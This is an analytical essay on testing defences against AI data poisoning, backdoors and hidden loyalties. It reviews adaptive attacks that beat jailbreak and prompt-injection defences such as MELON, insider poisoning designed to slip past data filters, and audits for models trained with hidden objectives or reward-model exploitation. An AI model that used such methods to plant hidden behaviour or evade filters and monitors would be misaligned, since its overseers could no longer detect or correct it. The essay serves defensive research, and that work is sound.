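Designers tested almost none of their new defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, picked 13 published defences that illustrated different ideas, without knowing in advance which would fail, and got past all 13. The designers had often reused an attack built against an older defence without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler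 than those the designers had tried, though no single strategy would have beaten every defence.

Those designers had complete access to their own systems and still missed the weaknesses. So full access in the first round produces a strong attacker only if the red team has the skill to use it and really wants to win. Organisers would repeat the designers' mistake if they took the blue team's failed attacks on its own defence as proof that the defence works.

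The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to break its safety rules. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but researchers typically test with a fixed list of known attacks or a generic automated attack given little computing power. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90 per cent against most of the defences. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, it rose from 2 per cent on the standard test to 96 per cent. PIGuard, a classifier that screens what the model reads, did better than most but still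 let through 71 per cent of attacks.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who together got past the defences in every scenario. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. They therefore advise companies to keep using human red teams and to give them the details of every defence in the system.

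These figures don't carry over directly to poisoning. An attacker targeting a finished model can see quickly whether a prompt worked and try again, while a poisoner has to wait for a training run. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take. Effort matters more for poisoning, since every attempt takes time and may expose the attacker. But Nasr and colleagues cite earlier work that broke defences against poisoning and backdoors in the same way, and designers of a data filter can just as easily make the mistake of testing it only against attacks they already had in mind.

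### How many tests each order needs

Suppose there are four levels of access, each including everything in the level below. If more access never hurts the attacker, the red team loses at every level below a single threshold and wins at every level from there up. Testing from the lowest level up until the red team first wins finds the same threshold as testing from the highest level down until it first loses.

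The falling and rising sequences can differ in speed. If the red team can't win at any level, the falling sequence needs one test and the rising sequence needs four. If the red team wins even at the lowest level, the numbers are reversed. Since defences have lost to adaptive attackers so often, a falling sequence may need several tests before the blue team wins. Starting in the middle and choosing the later tests well takes at most three tests instead of four, which is enough to distinguish the five possible answers (a threshold at one of the four levels, or no red-team win at all).

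Researchers can skip more tests when they vary two things at once. The invented example below varies access and insertion volume, and only the numbered cells need a test.

| Red team's access | 10 poisoned examples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also inspects the model midway through training | Test 1: loses | Test 2: wins | Wins | Wins |
| Also practises against the defence | Loses | Test 3: loses | Test 4: wins | Wins |
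| Also reads the defence's code | Loses | Loses | Test 5: loses | Test 6: wins |
| Only inserts data | Loses | Loses | Loses | Test 7: loses |

The researchers start with the most access and the fewest poisoned examples. If the red team loses, it would also lose with the same number of examples and less access, so that settles the column and they move one cell right. If it wins, it would also win with the same access and more examples, so that settles the rest of the row and they move one cell down. Each test settles a row or a column, so a four-by-four grid needs at most seven tests instead of 16. No method can guarantee fewer, because there are 70 ways to draw the boundary between wins and losses, and six tests with two possible results each can distinguish only 64.

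At 20 training runs per test, the researchers need 140 runs instead of 320. On the quickest route through the grid, the red team gains poisoned examples but loses access, so the attacker gets neither steadily stronger nor steadily weaker.

This argument depends on the assumption that more access and more poison never hurt the attacker. A perfect attacker could ignore any access that didn't help, but real red teams sometimes do worse with more access. Athalye and colleagues re-tested a defence called thermometer encoding, which changes how a classifier represents the colours in an image. Its designers had attacked it with full access and left the classifier 80 per cent accurate. Adversarial examples made on a different classifier, without that access, cut the original classifier's accuracy to 67 per cent. Athalye and colleagues treat such a result as a sign that the attack with full access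 is faulty, and their own attack cut the accuracy to 30 per cent.

Researchers who run only the seven tests can never discover such a reversal, because every possible series of results fits the assumption. A wrong result can also cause errors in other cells, because researchers use each test to fill in cells they don't check. If each test has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer, at least one of the seven will be wrong about 30 per cent of the time. The assumption is doubtful for insertion volume, because more poison can make an attack easier to notice. Researchers can reduce this problem by treating each volume as a ceiling and letting the red team use less.

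### What a red team can't forget

A more serious difficulty is that the red team remembers what it learned in earlier rounds. Even if the organisers revoke its access to a server, it will still know how the filter works.

Suppose a red team new to the exercise could beat a filter only by practising against it. In a falling sequence, the team practises in the first round and discovers a kind of poison that the filter misses. The next round forbids practice, but the team wins again with the same kind of poison, and it may keep winning down to the lowest level of access. The researchers would wrongly conclude that preventing practice does nothing, and the company might stop preventing it even though the filter depends on that protection.

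A rising sequence avoids this mistake because the red team never carries knowledge down from a higher level, but the team still gains experience. If the organisers tell it after each attempt whether the blue team caught the poison, the early rounds serve as practice. The red team might then win the third round more because of what it learned from two failures than because of the access it has just received.

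The cleanest solution is to use a new red team for every level and assign people at random so that differences in skill tend to even out, but skilled attackers are scarce. Another is to change the filter's settings between rounds so that old knowledge becomes less useful, but then the defence is no longer frozen and the rounds are harder to compare. Banerjee and Aarne give the red team three advantages at the start, and the organisers can fully withdraw only the access. They can shorten the time allowed in later rounds, but the team keeps whatever it worked out earlier. A falling sequence would therefore give the clearest results if the red team knew the defence throughout and lost only access, and a separate test measured the effect of knowledge.

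A falling sequence can also miss the cheapest protection. A defence might hold if the company either hides the filter or requires two people to approve every change to the data. If the researchers begin by hiding the filter, the blue team starts to win and the exercise ends. The researchers don't learn that the approval rule, which might cost less, would also have been enough.

### Whether to keep the filter secret

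Davidson would keep the details of the filter from most staff, and so would Banerjee and Aarne. This seems to conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A filter that works only while its design is secret would not meet that standard.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the cryptographic tradition does allow some secrets. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks, and that an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Encryption keys meet both conditions, but the overall design of a data filter doesn't meet the first, because a company might need months to develop a different one. It may not meet the second either, because an employee who can see which examples the filter removed can gradually infer its criteria.

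Keeping a smaller secret, such as the exact test prompts, works better. An auditor can draw new prompts at random for each audit, even if everybody knows the kinds of situation they come from. An attacker who had the exact list could train the model to behave well on every prompt, but knowing only how the auditor chooses them isn't enough to do this. A company could therefore assume that the design will leak and concentrate on protecting the details it can change.

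Secrecy also has drawbacks. Dividing the work on filters among separate teams slows it down and, as Banerjee and Aarne warn, concentrates power in the few people who still see the whole pipeline. If one of those people is the attacker, secrecy won't keep the design from them, and their colleagues may not know enough to notice the attack. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends "zero-trust governance" of access to the training pipeline, which means that the company keeps checking everyone's access, whatever their rank. The agenda explicitly includes executives.

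A filter that few people can read may also be easier to sabotage. An attacker could replace it with a weaker version or poison the examples the company used to train it, which Banerjee and Aarne call a "meta poisoning attack". They propose that several people approve each update to the filter, as with changes to the data. Those people have to understand the filter, so the company can't restrict knowledge of it too tightly. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the filter. Tramèr and colleagues could study the source code of all 13 defences they examined because the designers had published it or provided it on request.

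Companies could use paired tests to measure how much secrecy helps a defence. Two red teams of similar skill would attack the same frozen defence with the same access, insertion volume and time, but only one would know how the defence works.

| Team without knowledge of the defence | Team with knowledge of it | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Loses | Loses | The defence doesn't need secrecy against attackers like these |
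| Loses | Wins | Secrecy is protecting the model, so a leak would be serious |
| Wins | Wins | Secrecy isn't enough, and the defence needs repair |
| Wins | Loses | The informed team probably attacked badly, so the test needs repeating |

Nasr and colleagues made this comparison for MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs a model once on the user's request, then again with the material it read during the first run and a request to summarise it. If the model takes one of the same actions in the second run, such as sending an email, the instruction probably came from the material and not from the user, so MELON raises an alarm. Its designers assumed that an attacker wouldn't know about the second request. An attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without explicit knowledge of MELON and 95 per cent with full knowledge.

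Secrecy therefore lowered the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points, but MELON still failed 76 per cent of the time. The attack reached that rate by proposing attempts, scoring them and improving the best ones. A poisoner would rarely get so much feedback, so secrecy might help more against poisoning, but only a paired test on a data filter could show whether it does.

A company also has to consider the chance that its secret leaks. Let *q* be that chance, *k* the attacker's success rate with knowledge of the defence and *u* the success rate without it. Compared with a defence everyone knows, secrecy reduces the average success rate by

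(1 − *q*)(*k* − *u*).

With a 30 per cent chance of a leak, the benefit for MELON would be about 13 percentage points. For an invented filter that fails to stop 35 per cent of informed attacks but stops all uninformed ones, it would be 24.5 points. The company could compare this benefit with the slower work and weaker oversight that secrecy brings. The average can mislead, however, because if a leak happens, the attacker succeeds at the full rate *k*, and the company may not know about the leak.

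Paired tests need more attempts than the difference between 76 and 95 per cent might suggest. With 20 attempts per side, these rates would mean about 15 and 19 wins. If knowledge made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still arise by chance about one time in eleven. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a test would need about 50 attempts per side. Researchers with only one red team would have to run all its uninformed attempts first, so part of any later improvement would come from experience.

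### Is an all-knowing attacker realistic?

One objection to starting with an all-knowing attacker is that no such attacker exists. A company that judged its defences only against an all-knowing red team might reject filters that would stop the people actually trying to poison its models. Nasr and colleagues accept that the classifiers they defeated can still block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

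Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, offer evidence for the objection. They surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about who can reach their data and models, and compared the answers with what researchers assume in six common types of attack, including poisoning and backdoors. Researchers often assumed that attackers have more access than they do in practice, and studies of poisoning and backdoors in particular assumed that they could alter an unrealistically large share of the training data. An attacker who could reach only 1 per cent of a company's data, for example, would have too little for most published poisoning attacks.

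The same survey also shows the limits of this objection. All six types of attack were possible in some of the companies' systems, and Grosse and colleagues note that some attacks need little data or few queries. They recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities, so the sample may not represent the whole industry. Most importantly, they asked what third parties can reach, and they warn that the real exposure may be larger. An employee could have all the access that an outsider lacks.

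Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely source of attacks and insiders a moderately likely one. They worry about junior researchers and engineers as well as executives, because junior staff attract less attention. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI systems automate AI research.

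A state could also combine an insider's knowledge with an outsider's access. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional attack in 2028, in which Chinese operatives steal the credentials of several pre-training engineers and work out what the company's filter misses. They then flood public code repositories with poison designed to pass the filter, without ever touching the company's dataset. A copy of the filter would also let them practise undetected on their own computers as often as they liked. An employee working alone would find this much harder.

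These attackers still wouldn't know everything. An engineer might see the filter but not the audit, and a stolen copy of the filter could be out of date. An all-knowing red team has more access and knowledge than most real insiders, but may have far less time and money. Banerjee and Aarne use three levels of attacker in their proposed security standards, adapted from a framework by the research organisation RAND. The lowest level has about ten experienced professionals and up to $1 million. The middle level has roughly 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, and the highest can use 1,000 people over several years and close to $1 billion. A security firm with full access and a few weeks might come close to the lowest level. A blue team that beats the firm still can't assume it would beat a determined state.

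## The case for auditors who are not told what was planted

Davidson's loop and Banerjee and Aarne's programme vary what the attacker knows, while other researchers vary what the defender knows. In a blind audit, the red team plants a behaviour in a model and the blue team has to find it without knowing what it is, or sometimes whether it exists.

The argument for blind audits is that a real defender isn't told which behaviour to look for. A company whose model has been poisoned has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and decide whether someone did it on purpose. A blue team that has been told the model writes insecure code can go straight to testing that code, but it only confirms an attack that somebody else discovered. Davidson's loop has this weakness after the first round, because the blue team studies the winning attack before repairing its defence.

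Blind audits are most informative when the blue team finds the behaviour, because an informed team could presumably have found it too. If a blind team fails, it may have looked in the wrong place. Informed audits are most informative when the team fails, because this shows that the behaviour is hard to find even for people who know where to look.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a blind audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during reinforcement learning. They first trained it on synthetic documents about invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that had appeared only in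 the documents, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim and not just a set of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams' methods included probing the model's behaviour, searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that researchers can often match to recognisable concepts. According to Lamerton and Roger, simply asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

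The audit shows that people can find a hidden objective without knowing what they are looking for. It is weaker evidence about what access they need. If access had made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. The three successful teams all had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show whether either alone would have been enough. That question matters for Davidson's Plan B, under which the auditors would have no data to search.

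The objective was also easier to come across than a password would be, because it affected ordinary answers. The training method may also have made it easier to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and an AI agent to audit them. The agent's success varied greatly with the training method. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and better training against confessing made auditing harder.

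### Sealed tests on thousands of models

The longest series of tests ran from 2020 to 2024 in TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) counts 19,264 models that the organisers trained for the programme, about half with backdoors. The programme assumed a buyer who receives a finished model and can't see how it was trained, which is close to Plan B.

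The competing research teams never saw the test models. They submitted detection software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran it on the sealed models with the network disconnected. The organisers didn't send the models out because people might then have solved the problem by hand, and the aim was to develop automatic detectors.

The tests were only partly blind. For each round, the organisers released practice models, some clean and some with backdoors, so the teams knew roughly what kind of trigger to expect. The sealed models tested whether the software could find new examples of that kind.

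The rounds became harder. Early triggers were coloured shapes on pictures of traffic signs. Later ones worked only on a certain type of object, in a certain part of the picture or in a certain colour. Some were colour filters over the whole picture, which caused trouble for detectors that searched for a small patch. The programme moved on to text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally large language models. The organisers also gradually released fewer practice models, because a real buyer would have few or none.

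The most successful detectors used trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to an input that makes it misbehave. Neural Cleanse is an early example. The table gives trigger inversion's best scores in six of the rounds. The score, called AUC, is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

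| Round | Practice models | Sealed test models | Best AUC from trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 120 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

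Scores stayed above 0.9 in most of these rounds even though the problems changed and the practice sets shrank. The other main approach, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model, was faster but became much less effective on large models.

Teams could submit new software about every 12 hours and see how it scored, so they might have fitted it to the sealed test models. To check for this, the organisers kept another set of models in reserve. In the image round they analysed, the detectors did no better on the test models than on the reserve models. However, they often did better on the practice models, and many detectors built for one image round performed poorly on models from another.

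BAIT, one of the detectors that achieved a perfect score on language models, exploits the way these models write one token at a time. If somebody has trained a model to give a fixed response, the first token of that response makes the rest unusually likely, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT tries every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible start and looks for a continuation to which the model gives a suspiciously high probability. When the organisers revised the round, BAIT scored 1.00 again on its first attempt, without any adjustment.

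This is a success for an auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the response. But the method depends on a fixed response. It offers no obvious way to find a secret loyalty or a password that removes refusals, because in those cases the model's words would vary with the request. The round also had only 12 test models. If half were clean and a detector raised no false alarms, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 39 per cent.

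The organisers had also admitted a poisoned model to the round only if each of its triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. They later tried the top four detectors, all with perfect scores, on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Results varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing. An attacker who can try the trigger many times might accept a less reliable backdoor. But weak backdoors aren't always harder to find. In a question-answering round from 2023, the detectors' AUC fell by a median of less than 0.05 on weaker backdoors.

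Reese and colleagues conclude that reducing the threat is feasible but not simple, but they still call large language models a "security crisis" because the possible inputs are too numerous to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The perfect score doesn't contradict this warning, because the April 2024 round used fixed phrases and fixed responses. The programme tested models with up to nine billion parameters and didn't cover advanced reasoning models or AI agents. Reese and colleagues recommend dedicated red teams and several layers of defence, including checks on where data and models come from.

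### Telling a compromised model from its clean twin

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, made the auditor's job easier by supplying a clean model for comparison. The red team trained two similar models, one with an undesirable behaviour, and the blue team had to identify that model and the behaviour. The red team also prepared hints, ranging from vague statistics to strong clues about the behaviour. The study had six rounds, two with image classifiers and four with language models.

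In round 1, the compromised classifier labelled any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The trigger worked about 90 per cent of the time. On ordinary pictures, the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.4 percentage points. The blue team tried five methods. Guessing would have been right half the time.

| What the method compares | Compromised model correctly identified |
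|---|---|
| How accuracy falls as random noise increases | 58 per cent |
| Internal features that only one of the models has | 9 of 15 pairs |
| Which pixels influence each decision | 11 of 15 pairs |
| Internal changes that alter the output most | 43 per cent |
| Errors after small, deliberately chosen changes to the picture | 82 per cent |

Someone tossing a coin would get at least nine of 15 pairs right 30 per cent of the time, and at least 11 right about 6 per cent of the time. Only the last method did convincingly better than chance. Its score rose to 100 per cent after the blue team got a hint that trucks were over-represented in the poisoned data. The same hint didn't help the noise test, which scored 54 per cent when the blue team looked only at trucks.

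Even the best method never reconstructed the red triangle, so it could identify the compromised model but not explain what was wrong with it. That might be enough for a company choosing between two models, but a company with a single suspect model would struggle to justify discarding it on such evidence.

Most of the image methods had no equivalent for language models, and the blue team relied more on hints with those models. The exception was round 3, when the red team put hidden instructions and fake personal data in a model's prompt. The blue team extracted the full instructions without any hints, but this round involved no poisoning.

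In round 4, the compromised model produced claims that incurable diseases could be cured. After a hint, the blue team asked for stories about people with cancer and noticed that one model tended to write happy endings, but it didn't work out the behaviour behind this. The team had already identified the compromised model from its architecture, because the red team had fine-tuned only that model with LoRA, a technique that adds small extra modules to a network. In round 5, the blue team discovered after a few hints that the model promoted a brand of detergent. In round 6, the red team had tried to erase a model's knowledge of Harry Potter, and the blue team needed a very strong hint to find the gap.

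The LoRA accident shows how easily a blind test can measure the wrong skill. A blue team might learn to recognise the red team's habits, which wouldn't help against a real attacker. TrojAI's organisers worried about a similar problem. A model with a backdoor can also be less accurate for unrelated reasons, so they tried to make every model accurate and robust, in case detectors learned to spot badly trained models instead of backdoors.

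The blue team also knew more than a real auditor would, since one model in each pair was always poisoned. It was never given two clean models, so the experiment can't show how often its methods would raise a false alarm in that case. A real auditor might still have a clean model for comparison. A company that suspects its fine-tuning data could compare the finished model with the version from before fine-tuning, provided nobody had poisoned that version too. Reese and colleagues found that having the clean original made fine-tuned backdoors significantly easier to detect.

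### How much an auditor must know to find a loyalty

Lamerton and Roger measured more systematically how much prior information helps an auditor. They audited their secretly loyal models, which had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, at five levels of knowledge. At each level they used five black-box techniques, including asking the model outright, writing the beginning of its answer for it, and letting it continue the user's side of the conversation. Each technique used ten prompts, with three answers per prompt, so the totals below cover 450 answers at each level across the three models.

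| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0 |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0 |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 21 |
| 5 | The condition and the principal | Lamerton and Roger no longer count this as an audit |

Knowing the activation condition but not the principal made no difference to the detection rate. Knowing the principal raised it to about 5 per cent, and 11 of the 21 successes came from simply asking the model about its loyalty. A less selective version of the 7-billion-parameter model, which activated in about a fifth of the conversations where it should have stayed inactive, was no easier to detect. None of its answers revealed the loyalty at the first three levels, and eight of 150 did at the fourth.

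Even a 5 per cent rate can be useful to an auditor, who can ask many times. Five of the 7-billion-parameter model's 30 answers to direct questions at level 4 revealed its loyalty. An auditor with a list of Banerjee's 25 or so high-priority principals could put the same 150 prompts to a model for each name and collect only about 3,750 answers.

The hard part would be recognising a true answer. Under pressure, models often invent hidden loyalties to fit the question. Lamerton and Roger used another AI model to judge the answers, then checked each one it flagged against the loyalty they had planted. Only 71 of the 106 were correct. A real auditor wouldn't know what had been planted, and so might believe an invented confession or dismiss a true one.

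Auditors who are not told what was planted can partly make up for this by comparing results across models and principals. After the same checking, the untrained versions of the models produced no false detections at any level. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the real principal. The detection rate was 18 per cent for the real principal and between 4 and 8 per cent for the others. An auditor could test many names and look for one with an unusually high detection rate.

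The clean models looked more like the trained ones in longer conversations. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that invents scenarios and talks to the model over several turns. At the first four levels, it gave the trained and clean models largely indistinguishable scores. At level 5, human reviewers saw loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of Petri's conversations with the three trained models. But they also saw what looked like loyal behaviour in 70 per cent of those with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 40 per cent for its trained version. The small model seems to have gone along with extreme requests whether or not anyone had trained it to, so an auditor without the clean control would have accused the wrong model.

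The samples are small, so the margins of error are wide. Petri held only 20 conversations with each model at each level. For the other techniques, no detections in 30 answers is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 9.5 per cent. If the three answers to each prompt always agreed, the effective sample would be ten and the limit would be 26 per cent. Rates that high are unlikely overall because the zeros were consistent across models and techniques, but those results all depend on the same small sets of handwritten prompts.

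The loyalty was also weaker than it first appears. It activated less reliably in Petri's improvised conversations than in those prepared for testing it. In versions where Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned examples with more clean data, it appeared in only three of Petri's 300 conversations. Some of the audits may therefore have failed more because the loyalty was weak than because it was well hidden. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable. That would make it more dangerous, but might also give the auditor more chances to see it.

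Lamerton and Roger suggest testing combinations of principals and activation conditions, with matched controls. With 25 principals, 40 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor would need 20,000 conversations per model. With 2,000 principals, the auditor would need 1.6 million. Even then, the right condition would have to be among the 40. They tested only black-box techniques and note that white-box methods might do better.

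### Whether ignorance makes the task impossible

In a LessWrong post that accompanies ToxScreen, Hughes, Xing and colleagues call a backdoor "good" if the model keeps its abilities and behaves reasonably enough to pass an ordinary audit. They argue that a defender can't protect against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. This claim, if true, would undermine blind audits altogether.

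Every model is full of behaviours that resemble backdoors. If a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a question, the model switches to Spanish. This is harmless, but mechanically it is much like a trigger and a planted response. A search for arbitrary backdoors would turn up many such examples. TrojAI provides some support for this. Its detectors raised false alarms about clean models that had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit some of these shortcuts just like a planted trigger.

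Their other reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for will find nothing. This is persuasive for black-box audits, but a white-box audit can look for changes in the weights, which are present even when nobody enters the trigger.

Some methods already exploit this. *Trigger in the Haystack*, the Microsoft scanner that had encouraging results on fixed responses, works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim. It gets the model to repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, looks for recurring strings and checks whether they have unusual effects. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it also recovered a working trigger in most of six models that had learned to write insecure code, where the response varies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via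 Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that needs only a clean reference model and ordinary text. It compares the internal activity of the suspect and reference models to locate the unusual computation and the topics related to it.

Hughes and colleagues could reply that the backdoors in these tests were not good ones, and they may be right. They found it easy to tell that something was "weird" about their own backdoored models, which they regard as unrealistically crude. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the tests on models that behave normally apart from the backdoor. But the claim that no blind method can find a good backdoor risks becoming true by definition, if any backdoor that such a method finds no longer counts as good.

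Their argument about harmless triggers is harder to answer. A blind method may find an odd string or computation, but someone still has to judge whether it is malicious. The auditor can do this without knowing the attacker's aim at the start, but needs a reasonable idea of what would count as harm. A string that makes the model write insecure code is suspicious whoever planted it. A slight preference for one politician is much more ambiguous, because the model could have picked it up from ordinary text.

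### Teams can't forget the answer

Like a red team, a blue team can't forget what it has learned, so it can audit a given model blind only once. Researchers can give the team a new model, but the team will still know what it learned about the red team's methods. Giving graded hints has the same flaw as gradually increasing access, because a team that succeeds after a hint has also had more time with the model, and that extra time may explain the success.

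Comparing a handful of teams also proves little. Suppose three informed teams find a behaviour and three blind teams miss it. If information made no difference, that result would still occur one time in 20, or one time in 70 with four teams on each side. Real results are rarely that clear. If informed teams succeed 75 per cent of the time and blind teams 25 per cent, an experiment would need between 15 and 20 teams on each side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few organisations could find 30 skilled audit teams that hadn't heard about the model.

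Software avoids part of this problem because a detector keeps no memory of the models it has examined, but its designers do, which is why TrojAI needed a reserve set as well as a sealed one. AI auditors can do more open-ended work and still start each audit with no memory of earlier ones. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor reads a model's answers knowing only that the model may have one hidden behaviour or none. It describes in its own words what it thinks the behaviour is, and a grader compares this with the truth. Researchers could run such an auditor at every level of knowledge without one audit affecting the next, as long as its training data didn't include published accounts of the models under test.

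This auditor's instructions require it to commit to the most likely behaviour even if the evidence is weak, which suits a test of discovery but could produce many false accusations in practice. To measure that risk, researchers would need to include plenty of clean models and count how often the auditor reports a planted behaviour that isn't there. A hundred audits of one model by one AI agent give a precise estimate of how that agent does on that model, but very little information about how it would do on others. A collection like the 56 models in AuditBench is more useful for judging that, because both the behaviours and the ways of teaching them vary.

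## Can data filters win when they are told what the attack is?

Researchers can give hints to a data filter as well as to an auditor. *Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) tested filters that were given no information about the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used a subtler attack and gave some of the filters a full description of it. The same four people wrote both studies, which began at LASR Labs, a London research programme on risks from advanced AI.

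Together, the studies are the closest published work to successive rounds of Davidson's loop, with important differences. The same researchers designed the attacks and the filters, so there was no separate blue team trying to win. They also never kept a winning attack fixed while repairing the filter it had beaten. Between the studies they changed the attack, most of the targets and several of the filters at once, which makes it hard to say what caused any difference in results. The extra help in the later study resembles Davidson's step 6, which gives a losing blue team more than it would normally have, but the study gave its filters almost everything, while he suggests small additions.

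### An insider with a legitimate job to do

The attacker in *Insider Training* is an employee, or a misaligned AI model, who can edit the training data or the rewards and knows what defences the company uses. The training run must also achieve something legitimate, because a run with no useful result would attract attention. The legitimate goal was to make Google's Gemma-3-12B give shorter answers. The hidden goal was to make it fond of turkeys in some runs and of the United Kingdom in others.

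Draganov and colleagues asked the trained model 50 times to name its favourite animal or country, and gave it 50 choices between the target and an alternative. Before training, the model never named the target and chose it about 20 per cent of the time. They counted an attack as successful if the trained model named the target more than 20 per cent of the time or chose it more than 40 per cent of the time.

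In the fine-tuning version, a copy of Gemma instructed to love the target wrote short answers to 10,000 everyday requests, and the researchers deleted answers that mentioned the target openly. In the reinforcement-learning version, the model answered 500 requests, and three graders scored its answers, one each for brevity, coherence and praise of the target. Some requests invited the model to discuss the target so that there would be praise to reward. The reinforcement-learning attack worked when a quarter of the requests were poisoned, whereas the fine-tuning attack needed about three-quarters.

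All the attacks also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. The researchers had said that a realistic attack must preserve the model's abilities, so none fully met that standard. Training the model to answer briefly may explain part of the drop.

### Three filters that don't know the attack

The study compared three filters with random removal of 10 per cent of the data.

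A word-frequency filter divides each word's frequency in the suspect data by its frequency in data known to be clean. It removes every example that contains a word with an unusually high ratio. This works well against attacks that repeat a strange string.

A semantic filter looks for unusual topics. It converts each example into 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then measures how closely the example resembles its neighbours in the suspect data, and subtracts how closely it resembles its neighbours in the clean data. A high result suggests that the example belongs to a cluster the clean data lacks.

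The third filter is a language-model judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. It reads up to 1,000 examples together and lists any suspicious themes, then reads every example separately and removes those that fit one of those themes.

The word-frequency and semantic filters each need a threshold for flagging examples. Draganov and colleagues set these using a separate clean dataset, so that the word-frequency filter would wrongly flag at most 5 per cent of that dataset and the semantic filter at most 1 per cent. The table shows the percentage of poisoned examples that each method removed from the training data, with the percentage of clean examples it removed by mistake in brackets.

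| Method | Fine-tuning, turkeys | Fine-tuning, UK | Reinforcement learning, turkeys | Reinforcement learning, UK (handmade requests) | Reinforcement learning, UK (existing requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10 | 10 | 7 (11) | 7 (11) | 8 (12) |
| Language-model judge | 4 | 10 | 19 (0) | 7 (3) | 23 (16) |
| Word frequency | 2 | 6 | 32 (1) | 11 (1) | 6 (3) |
| Semantic | 16 | 7 | 68 (1) | 6 (0) | 11 (0) |

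On the fine-tuning data, the word-frequency filter flagged 2 and 6 per cent of the examples, about what we would expect if there were no poison. The semantic filter did much better on the turkey requests, probably because turkeys come up in only 0.1 per cent of the original dataset, compared with 2.2 per cent for Britain.

These rates determine how much of the remaining data is poisoned. If a share *p* was poisoned to begin with, and the filter has a true positive rate *t* and a false positive rate *f*, the share afterwards is

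*p*′ = *p*(1 − *t*) / [*p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The semantic filter therefore cut the poisoned share from 25 per cent to about 10 per cent for the turkey requests, but only to 24 per cent for the handmade UK requests. The fine-tuning data contained no clean examples, so *p* was 1 and would stay at 1 whatever a filter removed.

After filtering, the model chose the target less often in nearly every reinforcement-learning test, while the fine-tuned models chose it as often as before. But removing data at random reduced the reinforcement-learning scores by about as much, even though it leaves the poisoned share almost unchanged. Draganov and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of these attacks had failed by chance. The filters consistently did better than random removal only on the turkey requests. The filters also examined only the requests, so they left the poisoned grader in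 place.

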